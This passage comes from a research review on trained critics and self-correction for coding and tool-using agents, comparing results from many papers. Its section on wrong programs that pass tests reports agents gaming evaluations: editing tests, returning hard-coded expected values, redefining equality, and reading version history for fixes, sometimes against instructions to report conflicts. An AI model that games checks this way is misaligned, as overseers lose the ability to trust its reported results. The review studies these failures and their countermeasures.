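The trained critic is much cheaper to run, though. With the 8B critic, the two Qwen agents cost $0.03 to $0.04 per issue, including the critic's own calls, compared with $0.17 to $0.27 with Opus as the critic. Adding the 8B critic lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's total cost from $0.08 to $0.03 because the agent needed fewer steps. These figures leave out the cost of training the critic, which includes the thousands of critiques that Opus wrote.

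### Other agents and other languages

Critics can help agents whose trajectories they were not trained on. A critic trained only on trajectories from Meta's CWM raised the two Qwen agents' scores by 2.6 and 3.6 points. In the main results, only one of the six agents, Qwen3-Next-80B, contributed to the critics' training data.

Transfer to other programming languages is less certain. All the training issues were in Python. On 300 issues from Multi-SWE-Bench, which covers other languages, the 8B critic raised Qwen3-Next-80B's score from 9.7% to 11.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 1.3% to 3.3%. Each gain is only six issues. These scores are from the paper's results table, and its introduction reports larger gains. The comparison doesn't include an untrained critic, so it doesn't show how much training added.

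The main benchmark may also have favoured the critic, because the critic was trained on different issues from the same software projects as the test issues. It could have learned facts about Django or SymPy as well as general debugging habits, and those facts would not help with a project in another language.

### Who solves the task?

A critic that can solve a task may give the agent the solution, and the agent's score then measures the critic's ability. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by giving Opus a more permissive prompt that allowed specific instructions and code. They took the prompt unchanged from SWE-PRM, an earlier critic for coding agents that Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues introduced in *When Agents Go Astray* (2025). The list of 12 errors also came from SWE-PRM. Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the issues with detailed advice and 26.8% with high-level advice.

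To see where the extra successes came from, the researchers took 50 issues and measured how much of each submitted fix the agent had copied from the critic.

| Advice from Opus, every 5 steps | Average share of lines copied | Fixes with over 30% copied | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 32% | 23 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| High-level | 1% | 1 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

In one case, Opus, the critic, wrote out a Django method before and after the change. The agent copied every line of its fix from Opus, and the fix worked. In another, Opus suggested either changing existing classes or adding a new one. The agent added a new class, which the real fix did not need, and its 46 lines of code failed. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that copying explains the higher score. The two cases fit that explanation, but the table does not show that the agent copied its fixes in the ten additional successes.

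When the critic supplies the code, the natural baseline is the critic doing the whole task. The paper does not report how many issues Opus would solve alone with the same tools, so a user cannot tell whether pairing an expensive critic with a cheap agent is better than using the expensive model alone.

A critic can tell the agent where the fault is, which is a large part of solving an issue, without giving it any lines to copy. The near absence of copied lines under high-level advice therefore does not prove that the agent solved the issue alone. On one SymPy issue, the agent was stuck because a missing package stopped it from running any code. The trained critic advised it to read the source instead, but also named the file, line and function call at fault, even though the teacher's prompt had forbidden such hints. The agent then submitted a correct fix.

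Training an 8B critic on detailed advice worked no better than training it on high-level advice. The critic trained on detailed advice raised Qwen3-32B to 12.6% and Qwen3-Next-80B to 24.6%, while the one trained on high-level advice raised them to 13.8% and 25.2%. These differences of six and three issues are too small to establish that high-level training is better. But the results suggest that an 8B student cannot learn to write the fixes that made its teacher's detailed advice so effective.

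*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an advisor with even more knowledge than Opus had. While coding agents generate training data, the advisor reads the reference solution and the hidden tests, but it may only give hints that the visible evidence supports. It reviews the agent's work each time the agent tries to finish. The agent solved 54.1% of 168,990 tasks alone, and a second run with the advisor on the failed tasks raised the total to 73.0%. The agent might have solved some of those tasks on a second attempt without advice, but *K2-Horizon* does not report results for unadvised second attempts. Because the advisor knows the answers, its success is also little evidence of how well a critic would do if it had to find the errors itself.

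### Choosing among finished attempts

A critic can also help without interrupting the agent, by scoring several finished attempts so that the system can submit the best one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B critic to do this in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained it on about 150,000 pieces of work that coding agents had done for real users. Only 4% had a usable measure of success, which was how much of the agent's code survived in the version the project finally accepted. To use the rest, they also trained the critic to predict 24 features labelled by another model, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user.

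The test used eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 issues where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the critic picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. The choice cannot change the result on the other 352 issues, so the gain over the whole benchmark is about 4.7 points, and it requires eight attempts per issue instead of one. Training on the features helped, since a critic trained only on code survival reached 63.6%. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks reached 45.6%, worse than a random choice.

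When the critic chose among four attempts by the same agent, the gain was only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from telling the two agents apart rather than from judging the quality of each attempt.

Wang and colleagues also report a gain of 17.7 points from accepting the first attempt that scores above a threshold, which took 1.35 attempts on average. This gain is hard to interpret because, under the same rule, the gain was 12.9 points with the benchmark-only critic, which was worse than chance at picking the best attempt.

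### What happens with stronger agents?

The agents in *Steer, Don't Solve* scored far below the best models even when the paper appeared. The highest score with a trained critic was 37.6%, while the best models had already reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI. The experimental settings may also have held the agents back, because they made the model always choose its most likely next word and limited each reply to 2,048 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B repeated a command three times in a row in 98.6% of its runs, so a critic had many easy errors to catch.

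The repair and breakage rates suggest that advice might not help a stronger agent. At the rates for GPT-OSS-120B, advice helps only an agent that solves fewer than about 60% of issues alone. For the other five agents, the break-even point is between 21% and 61%. A stronger agent would have different rates, but the critic would have to turn far fewer of its successes into failures to be worth using.

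Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found that a trained critic can make an agent perform much worse, though the tasks did not involve coding. They trained the critic to predict whether an attempt would fail, and it separated failures from successes well, with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On HotpotQA, the best version of this intervention lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score from 64.0% to 38.5% and left GLM-4.7's unchanged. On ALFWorld, where Qwen3-8B solved only 5.8% of tasks, warnings raised its score to 8.6%.

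Nearly all the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give a correct answer. Even an oracle that intervened only in attempts that would otherwise fail raised scores by just 4.0 to 7.7 points. An oracle that picked the better of two finished attempts raised them by 6.7 to 11.0 points, which favours Wang and colleagues' approach where a second attempt is practical. The warnings contained no diagnosis. MiniMax-M2.1's score fell further, to 24.7%, when Vasudev and colleagues had the agent's own model explain the problem, though better advice might do less harm.

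Tests on stronger coding agents show modest gains. *Opera* (2026) compares several critics that advise Qwen3.8-27B, including its own implementation of SWE-PRM.

| Benchmark | Score with SWE-PRM | Gain with Opera's critic | Opera's lead over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 68.9% | 7.9 points | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, 100 tasks | 77.7% | 4.0 points | 0.6 points |
| DeepSWE | 36.6% | 8.9 points | 1.8 points |

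These figures imply that SWE-PRM itself gained at most about 6, 3 and 7 points. Stronger agents tended to gain less. Opera's critic added 15.0 points for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Pro, nearly four times as much as for Qwen3.8-27B. Very weak agents can also gain little, because they cannot carry out the advice. *Opera* compares complete systems, so its gains do not measure the effect of training a critic.

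The evidence from real use also concerns an untrained critic. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a prompted model that watches coding agents at Meta and advises them when they loop, misuse a tool or depart from instructions. In a 15-day trial on half of the live traffic, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. Nanda and colleagues did not measure whether the agents wrote correct code more often.

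They also report that agents recovered from 91% of problems after a single piece of advice, but some would have recovered without it. In a separate comparison, the monitor found problems in 15.1% of its checks when it gave advice and 18.6% when it only watched. This effect is much smaller than the 91% figure suggests, although advice cannot prevent an agent's first mistake. In the unrecovered cases they examined, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the advice (37%).

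Better timing could reduce the harm to attempts that are going well. Gandhi and colleagues interrupt the agent at fixed intervals, whereas the system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) checks every step and calls an advisor only when the agent's behaviour drifts. Polezhaev and colleagues let the agent decide when to ask.

None of these studies tests a trained mid-task critic on a frontier coding agent, and SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good benchmark for such a test. In 35.5% of the tasks that OpenAI audited, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a particular function name that the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour missing from the task description. A critic could not work out these requirements by reasoning about the issue, but it could help an agent meet them if it had memorized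 the original fix.

That possibility matters most for the copying experiment. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.5 could recall the exact code change for one issue and quote a comment from the source file word for word. If Opus 4.6 remembers fixes too, some of its detailed advice may have come from memory rather than diagnosis. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers.

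## Is a separate reflector better than training the agent to correct itself?

Instead of training a reflector, researchers can train the agent to attempt a task, find its own mistakes and revise. Re-ReST trains the agent on a reflector's corrections, but the methods below also teach the agent to correct itself. When the agent's weights are available, the comparisons closest to a fair test favour training the agent over training only a critic, and training both works better still. But the evidence is mostly indirect, because none of these papers trains an advising reflector and a self-correcting agent with the same amount of compute, and much of their reported gain comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on the agent's answers.

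### Why copying corrections is not enough

Most of this work starts from SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answers a question, reads its answer, and writes a second one without feedback on whether the first was right.

Kumar and colleagues found two faults in teaching self-correction by fine-tuning a model to follow its own wrong answers with right ones. The wrong answers come from the model before training, and the trained model makes different mistakes. The model also learns to leave its first answer almost unchanged, since small edits rarely do harm. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers has a similar weakness, because a model can earn a high reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it.

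SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. At first only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the untrained model, so the model can only earn more by revising better. Later both answers earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus of

α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is greater than 1. Fixing an answer earns α, breaking one costs α, and repeating one earns no bonus.

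The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems. The repair and breakage rates are calculated from the reported shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary RL on one answer | 61.8% | 59.4% | – | – |
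| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Revision lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. At the trained model's rates of making and correcting errors, revision helps any agent that starts below 86% accuracy. At the untrained model's rates, that threshold is 24%.

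Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.8% with a single answer, so learning to revise added 2.6 points but required a second answer. That second answer can still be a good use of compute. Voting over 32 solutions per problem gained 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions and revising each once gained 10.5.

### Rewarding only the reflection

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), an agent that fails an automatic check writes a short reflection and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards only the words of the reflection, not the answer. This is meant to teach the model to reflect in general, not to solve one kind of task.

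In one of the two tasks, Countdown, the model has to reach a target using each of the given numbers once. For example, asked to make 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23, it might answer 4 × (23 − 4), which equals 76 but leaves out 73. A useful reflection would mention the missing 73, and the retry might then be (4 × 23 − 73) × 4. In the other task, the model has to choose the right software tool and fill in its arguments.

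| Model and task | First try, before training | With retry, before | First try, after training | With retry, after | Repair rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, tools | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 9%, 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tools | 64.9% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 17%, 20% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% | 4%, 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% | 9%, 15% |

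Even after training, something must determine whether the agent's first attempt failed, because the agent reflects only after a failure. A program can do this for Countdown by checking the arithmetic, but the experiment checked tool calls against reference answers.

The model got better at repair, but most of the improvement was on the first try, before it wrote any reflection. Bensal and colleagues suggest that the training improved the model's general reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that rewarding a reflection that works through the problem also teaches the model to solve it, because the same weights produce both the reflection and the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to solve the problem directly, but their results do not include it as a baseline.

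*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary GRPO training on the answers with Reflect, Retry, Reward on five mathematics benchmarks, and ordinary training scored slightly higher. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 62.5%, compared with 61.6% for Reflect, Retry, Reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 76.4% and 75.6%. Prompting the same models to check their answers, without any training, added 0.4 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger.

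Their own method, ScRPO, combines the two kinds of training. It trains on answers with GRPO, collects the wrong ones, and every five steps has the model analyse and correct some of them, again rewarding only the analysis. It averaged 64.8% with the smaller model and 77.8% with the larger. ScRPO also keeps only problems the model solves between a third and two thirds of the time. Without this filter, its lead over GRPO shrinks to 1.2 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger. Rewarding reflections may therefore be a useful addition to ordinary training, but these results give little reason to use it as a replacement.

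### Finding bugs without running the program

*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B to write a program, a reflection on its bugs, and a revised program in a single response. Test results determine the reward during training, but the trained model works without them. The reward is zero if the response doesn't follow the required format. Otherwise it depends on whether the final program passes the tests, whether each revision improved on the last, and how few reflections the model used.

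| | Qwen3-8B | ReflexiCoder, one program | ReflexiCoder, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 70.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Average tokens, BigCodeBench | 5,214 | 3,477 | 2,422 |

As with Reflect, Retry, Reward, most of the gain appears before the model reflects. Turning reflection on adds 0.2 to 1.9 points. It also makes responses shorter, because the model uses far fewer reasoning tokens before it writes the first program.

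The last two columns come from separate runs, one without the system prompt that asks for reflection and one with it, so they don't show how many programs the model repaired within a run. That number would be useful because part of the reward is higher when the first attempt is poor. For a response with one reflection, the efficiency bonus is about 2 if the reflection turns a completely wrong program into a correct one, but only 1 if the program was correct from the start.

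The model also did not learn to decide whether a program needed further review. It reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems.

Jiang and colleagues also trained the same model with a plain reward for passing the tests. ReflexiCoder scored 5.2 points higher than this version on average across three hard benchmarks. Removing either the required format or the reward for improvement lowered ReflexiCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 52.2% to about 39%, close to the untrained model's 37.8%. The format mattered more on CodeForces, where removing it lowered the score from 37.3% to 24.8%, while removing the reward for improvement lowered it to 34.1%.

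### Judging an attempt from its feedback

An agent that can run a database query or use a tool has evidence beyond its own reasoning, but it may misread that evidence. In *Closing the Reflection Gap*, Zhu (2026) trains agents that turn questions into database queries. After seeing what its query returns, the agent marks its answer as right or wrong. In the longer version of the task, it can try again, for up to six turns. It is never told whether its answer is correct.

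Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to write better queries, but it does not teach it well to flag its answers honestly. If the agent gives a wrong answer and correctly flags it as wrong, the attempt still earns a low reward, so training makes that flag less likely. For the first two thirds of training, Zhu adds 0.1 to the reward whenever the flag matches the outcome, then removes the bonus so that the rest of training can focus on accuracy.

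With a 7-billion-parameter agent over several turns, the share of answers flagged as wrong that were actually right fell from 44.4% under ordinary training to 7.7% with the bonus, but the agent also flagged far fewer answers. The paper's average scores imply that it flagged about 7% of its answers and caught about 15% of its errors after ordinary training, compared with fewer than 2% and about 6% with the bonus. It may have noticed and fixed other errors in earlier turns, but it still marked most of its wrong final answers as right. The bonus worked better for a smaller agent with only one turn, which raised almost no false alarms and caught about as many errors as it had without the bonus.

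More reliable flags can also replace some of the reference answers in training. Zhu continued training the smaller agent with its own flags as the only reward. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.9% when the agent had first trained with the bonus. Without that earlier training, it rose only from 68.3% to 68.8%, because the agent soon marked nearly everything as right.

In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), after every training attempt, an agent estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson for similar tasks. The agent earns extra reward when the estimated progress exceeds its best average success rate so far. A memory stores the lessons, and half of the later training attempts start with some of them in the prompt.

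One version of RetroAgent only prompts the agent to reflect. Another also trains the reflection by rewarding correct predictions of success. Unlike Retroformer's reward, this reward does not depend on whether a lesson helps the next attempt. In the table, Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, prompted reflection | Qwen2.5-7B, trained reflection | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted reflection | Llama-3.1-8B, trained reflection |
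|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.7% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| WebShop | 78.9% | 82.3% | 71.9% | 80.5% |
| Sokoban | 32.6% | 38.3% | 39.1% | 24.5% |
| MineSweeper | 47.9% | 48.2% | 52.3% | 59.9% |
| Average | 62.8% | 66.1% | 64.1% | 64.1% |

Training the reflection helped Qwen on every task but did not change Llama's average. The comparison is harder to interpret because the prompted version had the advantage of seeing the real outcome and an earlier attempt that had ended differently. In a cleaner test, training without the reward for correct predictions lowered Qwen's WebShop score from 82.3% to 75.8%.

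After training, RetroAgent needs only observations from its environment to make a single attempt, like any shopping or household agent, and no verdict on the attempt. Stored lessons do help, however. Without them, Qwen scored 77.1% on WebShop with trained reflection and 76.8% with prompted reflection, so on that task most of the gain from training the reflection depended on the lessons.

These experiments also show a drawback of using the same weights for both jobs. As training improved the agent's actions, the prompted version got steadily worse at judging its attempts, even though it was told the outcome. Training the reflection prevented this. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that on Llama the two kinds of training interfered with each other, which would explain the drop on Sokoban.

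### Practising recovery with hints

*RetroAgent* and *Reflect, Retry, Reward* both reflect only after an attempt has ended. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) trains agents to recover during an attempt, with hints from a stronger model.

1. The agent attempts a task several times. The method looks for points where attempts that began with the same steps went separate ways and ended with different rewards, and for places where one attempt went in a circle.
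2. The stronger model reads the steps in question and writes a hint about what to reconsider.
3. The environment returns to its saved state, and the agent continues from there with the hint.
4. The agent's new actions earn the difference between the new final reward and the original one. The training text leaves out the hint, so that the agent learns to recover without it.

In use, the agent has only the results of its tools to check its work against. In one example, it has to set a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan on a dollar account. It converts the sum and sets the limit in the same step, but enters 20,000. When the conversion gives 2,857.14, it notices the mistake and corrects the limit.

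Such recoveries are still uncommon. Untrained Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, as judged by another language model. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but left this rate largely unchanged, and ReflectPO raised it by only another 2.5 percentage points.

Agents also have to cope with errors they did not cause. For *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 24,510 real error messages from software tools and inserted similar failures into 557 simulated services. Nine models attempted tasks in these services, and an analyser compared the successes with the failures to write 1,170 recovery rules. The agent, Qwen3-8B, then practised by continuing from one of its own mistakes with a rule to guide it, restarting a failed task with a rule, or responding to a simulated user's correction. Fine-tuning used only the successful continuations, without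 the rules.

The agent was then trained with reinforcement learning, with failures inserted into some attempts. During this training, the agent's own model also scored each of the agent's words twice, once with the relevant rule in its prompt and once without. The difference between the two scores gives feedback on individual decisions, in addition to the single signal from the final outcome of the attempt.

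Agent-Reflex averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for the untrained model and 44.7 for the same model with Reflexion. This difference is not all due to learning to reflect, because Agent-Reflex also trained on many simulated tasks and Reflexion trained on none. EnvScaler is a better comparison because it trains the same model in simulated environments but has no reflection stage, and it scored 50.9. On customer-service tasks disrupted by faulty tools or difficult users, removing the practice at continuing from its own mistakes lowered Agent-Reflex's average score by 4.6 points, more than removing any other part.

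When in use, Agent-Reflex reads tool results but needs no verdict, rules or second model. It is still sensitive to bad feedback. When tools failed, its score on the customer-service tasks fell from 62.1% to 38.4%.

### What remains after ordinary reinforcement learning

An untrained model is too weak a baseline for these methods, because a researcher who can train the agent can reward it for right answers instead. Three of the papers report scores for agents trained that way.

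| Method and test | Ordinary RL | Method's score | Information needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetroAgent, WebShop | 74.7% | 82.3% | Shop pages, stored lessons |
| Zhu's method, database queries | 75.1% | 76.5% | Query results |
| ReflectPO, tool use | 41.3% | 45.4% | Tool results |

About half of RetroAgent's headline gain on WebShop comes from a change in how rewards add up over an attempt rather than from reflection. That change alone raised ordinary GRPO from the 66.9% in the paper's main comparison to 74.7%, so 74.7% is the better baseline for measuring what reflection adds.

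Part of ReflectPO's gain also comes from working out which actions in an attempt led to a better or worse result and crediting them separately. This alone raised the score by 1.9 points, and practice with hints added another 2.1.

Reflection can make training more efficient even when the final gain is modest. RetroAgent with trained reflection reached ordinary GRPO's best score in 32% less time, though its full training run took longer. ReflectPO did better on validation tasks than ordinary reinforcement learning when the agent wrote the same number of tokens in training. That count excludes text from the stronger model that writes the hints.

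### Training a critic and an agent together

Researchers can train a separate reflector and the agent together. In ECHO, training the critic alongside the agent worked much better than keeping the critic frozen. In ExecuCritic, the agent and critic also share most of their weights. Both use the same frozen Qwen3-8B model, and each has its own adapter, a small set of trained parameters that changes the model's behaviour.

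The coder writes eight programs for each problem. Tests show which pass, while the critic predicts the results and writes a short diagnosis of each failure. The critic learns from the real results. The coder's advantage for program i is

Ãᵢ = Aᵢ + 0.5 × ρ × Sᵢ

where Aᵢ is the usual GRPO advantage from the tests and Sᵢ is the critic's score compared with its average for the group. The rank correlation ρ measures how well the critic's scores agree with the tests on these eight programs. If they agree well, the critic's scores count for more, and if they are unrelated, the coder learns only from the tests.

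This protects the coder from a bad critic, but it also limits what the coder can learn from the critic. If all eight programs fail, there is no ranking for the critic to match, so the formula gives the coder no training signal. The critic therefore can't help in these cases, where ordinary GRPO also gets stuck.

Cao and He compare several ways of dividing the training, using the same base model and token budget for the main alternatives. They report scores averaged over six coding benchmarks.

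| What reinforcement learning or critic training changes | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither; the coder is only fine-tuned | 40.1% |
| Critic only, used to rank the coder's programs | 42.5% |
| Coder only | 44.9% |
| Critic first, then coder | 46.2% |
| Both together | 48.3% |

Here, training only the coder gained twice as much as training only the critic. But the critic only chose among finished programs, and it might have helped more by advising on revisions. The systems also run tests while solving problems, so these scores don't measure how well a coder would do if it submitted one untested program. Even with at most two test runs per problem, the joint system scored 45.8%, compared with 43.2% for the coder trained alone.

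A result from Polezhaev and colleagues, whose critic does give advice, supports the same conclusion. On MuSiQue, their small agent did slightly better when they trained it directly (49.7%) than when a trained critic of the same size advised it (46.9%), and direct training required only one model.

### Where a separate reflector has the advantage

Training an agent to correct itself requires access to its weights, which Retroformer did not have for GPT-3. Many of the strongest models are still available only through an online service.

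Leaving the agent's weights unchanged also avoids side effects on other tasks. Most of the models that Bensal and colleagues trained had scores that changed by less than a point on four general benchmarks, but Qwen2.5-7B lost about 2 points on both GSM8K and MATH after learning to reflect on Countdown problems.

A separate reflector can be reused with different agents. Gandhi and colleagues trained critics that advised six coding agents. Asawa and colleagues trained a tax advisor with GPT-4.1 mini, and it also helped GPT-5.2. Training an agent to correct itself changes only that agent's weights, so a team that switches to a new model has to repeat the training.

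A self-correcting agent usually needs less memory and computation than an agent with a separate reflector of the same size. At two bytes per parameter, two 8-billion-parameter models take up about 32 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for one. Adapters on a shared model, as in ExecuCritic, avoid most of the extra memory. A separate reflector also has to process the task and the whole attempt before writing anything, while the agent has already processed both. The self-correcting agent's advantage can shrink or reverse when the alternative is a small reflector advising a large agent, especially if the advice saves steps, as it did for Qwen3-Next-80B in the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues.

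It is less clear whether a separate reflector is better at seeing mistakes. A model reviewing its own work may repeat the reasoning that misled it. Dong and colleagues argue that an agent that has accepted a plausible but wrong tool result will rarely contradict it in a critique. They also collected attempts from nine models in five families, because attempts by one model tend to cluster around its own habits. Li and Cai cite a benchmark on which tool-using models were worse at detecting their own errors than errors from outside.

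But a reflector with separate weights may miss the same errors as the agent. In Re-ReST, CTRL and ECHO, the reflector starts as a copy of the agent's model, so it is likely to have the same gaps in knowledge. In ExecuCritic, removing the shared backbone lowered the average score from 48.3% to 46.9%. Olausson and colleagues found that explanations from another model led to better repairs, but that model was also stronger than the agent. Researchers would need to compare equally capable reflectors from the agent's model family and from a different one to measure how much independence itself helps.

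## Why do trained reflectors still fail?

A trained reflector helps only if the feedback is accurate, the reflector diagnoses the error correctly, the agent acts on the advice, and the training reward measures what the researchers wanted. Experiments have found failures at each of these points. Most remedies are partial and have drawbacks. For example, stronger tests reject some correct programs, and more cautious critics find fewer bugs. The least understood problem is that agents often fail to use good advice.

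### Wrong programs that pass the tests

*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. Coding agents had written 584 fixes that passed on those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two causes. Some tests never run the code the fix changed, and others run it but check too little, like the three tests for `check`. Feedback can also be accurate but uninformative, as on WebShop, where the score doesn't show which requirement a product misses.

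A reflector rewarded by weak tests can learn to give bad advice, because advice that leads the agent to a wrong program earns full reward if the program passes. The same wrong program passes every time, so the error doesn't average out over training as random noise would.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of such errors on a model that writes programs itself. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using the original tests (about three per task) to reward one and about 105 extra tests per task to reward the other. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. They passed 2,821 programs that the extra tests rejected, and an audit confirmed that 47.6% of these were wrong.

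Even so, the two versions ended only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow over 400 training steps, and the model had already produced the same wrong outputs before training. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the tests. However, the models were small and the training runs were short.

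Stronger models do exploit tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of coding tasks to contradict the task description, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. In one task, the correct answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. Agents had instructions to stop and report such conflicts, but GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test value, and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test input and returned the expected value, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

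Letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed raised their average pass rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. These experiments didn't include a reflector, but one rewarded only for passing tests would get the same reward for recommending a special case for the tests as for finding the bug.

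Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. On the SWE-bench equivalent, letting it stop and ask for human help cut cheating from 54% to 9%, though this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but lowered scores on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores but stopped only the agents that cheated by editing tests.

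Training needs similar protection. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents in training looked in the project's version history, where the real fix may appear, in 4.6 to 20.5% of cases and edited test files in 2.4 to 19.4%. To guard against this, *LEGO-RL* removes the history while the agent works and withholds the tests until grading.

Adding tests to catch wrong solutions can also cause correct ones to be rejected. On one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests reduced the pass rate of wrong solutions from 20.3% to 3.0%, but they also rejected about a fifth of the solutions labelled correct. A reflector trained on those tests would sometimes receive no reward for good advice.

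### Critics that invent problems

A critic can also be wrong even when its training data are good. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family critic, on human ratings rather than test results. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used PPO to train CriticGPT to score well on the reward model.

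CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it reported far more trivial or non-existent problems than people did, though fewer than untrained ChatGPT. The more claims a critique contained, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and a false one.

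McAleese and colleagues tried two ways to reduce CriticGPT's false bug reports. First, they generated 28 candidate critiques and selected one by its predicted rating and number of comments. Changing the weight on the number of comments could either increase the real bugs caught or reduce the false ones reported, but not both. Second, they had contractors edit CriticGPT's drafts. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, but an automatic loop has no person to remove false comments before the agent acts on them.

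OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT's approach was not suitable for deployment. The company reports that a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex with access to the whole code repository, found more real bugs and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5. The newer reviewer still faces the trade-off between finding bugs and avoiding false alarms. Depending on its instructions, it can report only the most certain faults or as many as possible.

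Recent tests show that untrained critics still often reject correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviewers of hardware designs, found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. The most effective remedy was to ask for the reasoning before the verdict. Asking for more explanation doesn't always help. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more elaborate prompts made reviewers reject correct programs more often. Acting only on confident objections doesn't eliminate the problem either. When GPT-5.4 judged answers to geometry problems, 21.6% of its high-confidence rejections were of correct answers (*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, 2026).

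Training on test results can make a model more likely to change correct code. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix programs with one faulty line, a job much like a rewriting reflector's. They then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct.

| Model and training | Faulty programs fixed | Lines edited per faulty program | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
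|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 36.5% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO on tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 41.2% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GRPO on tests only | 63.9% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
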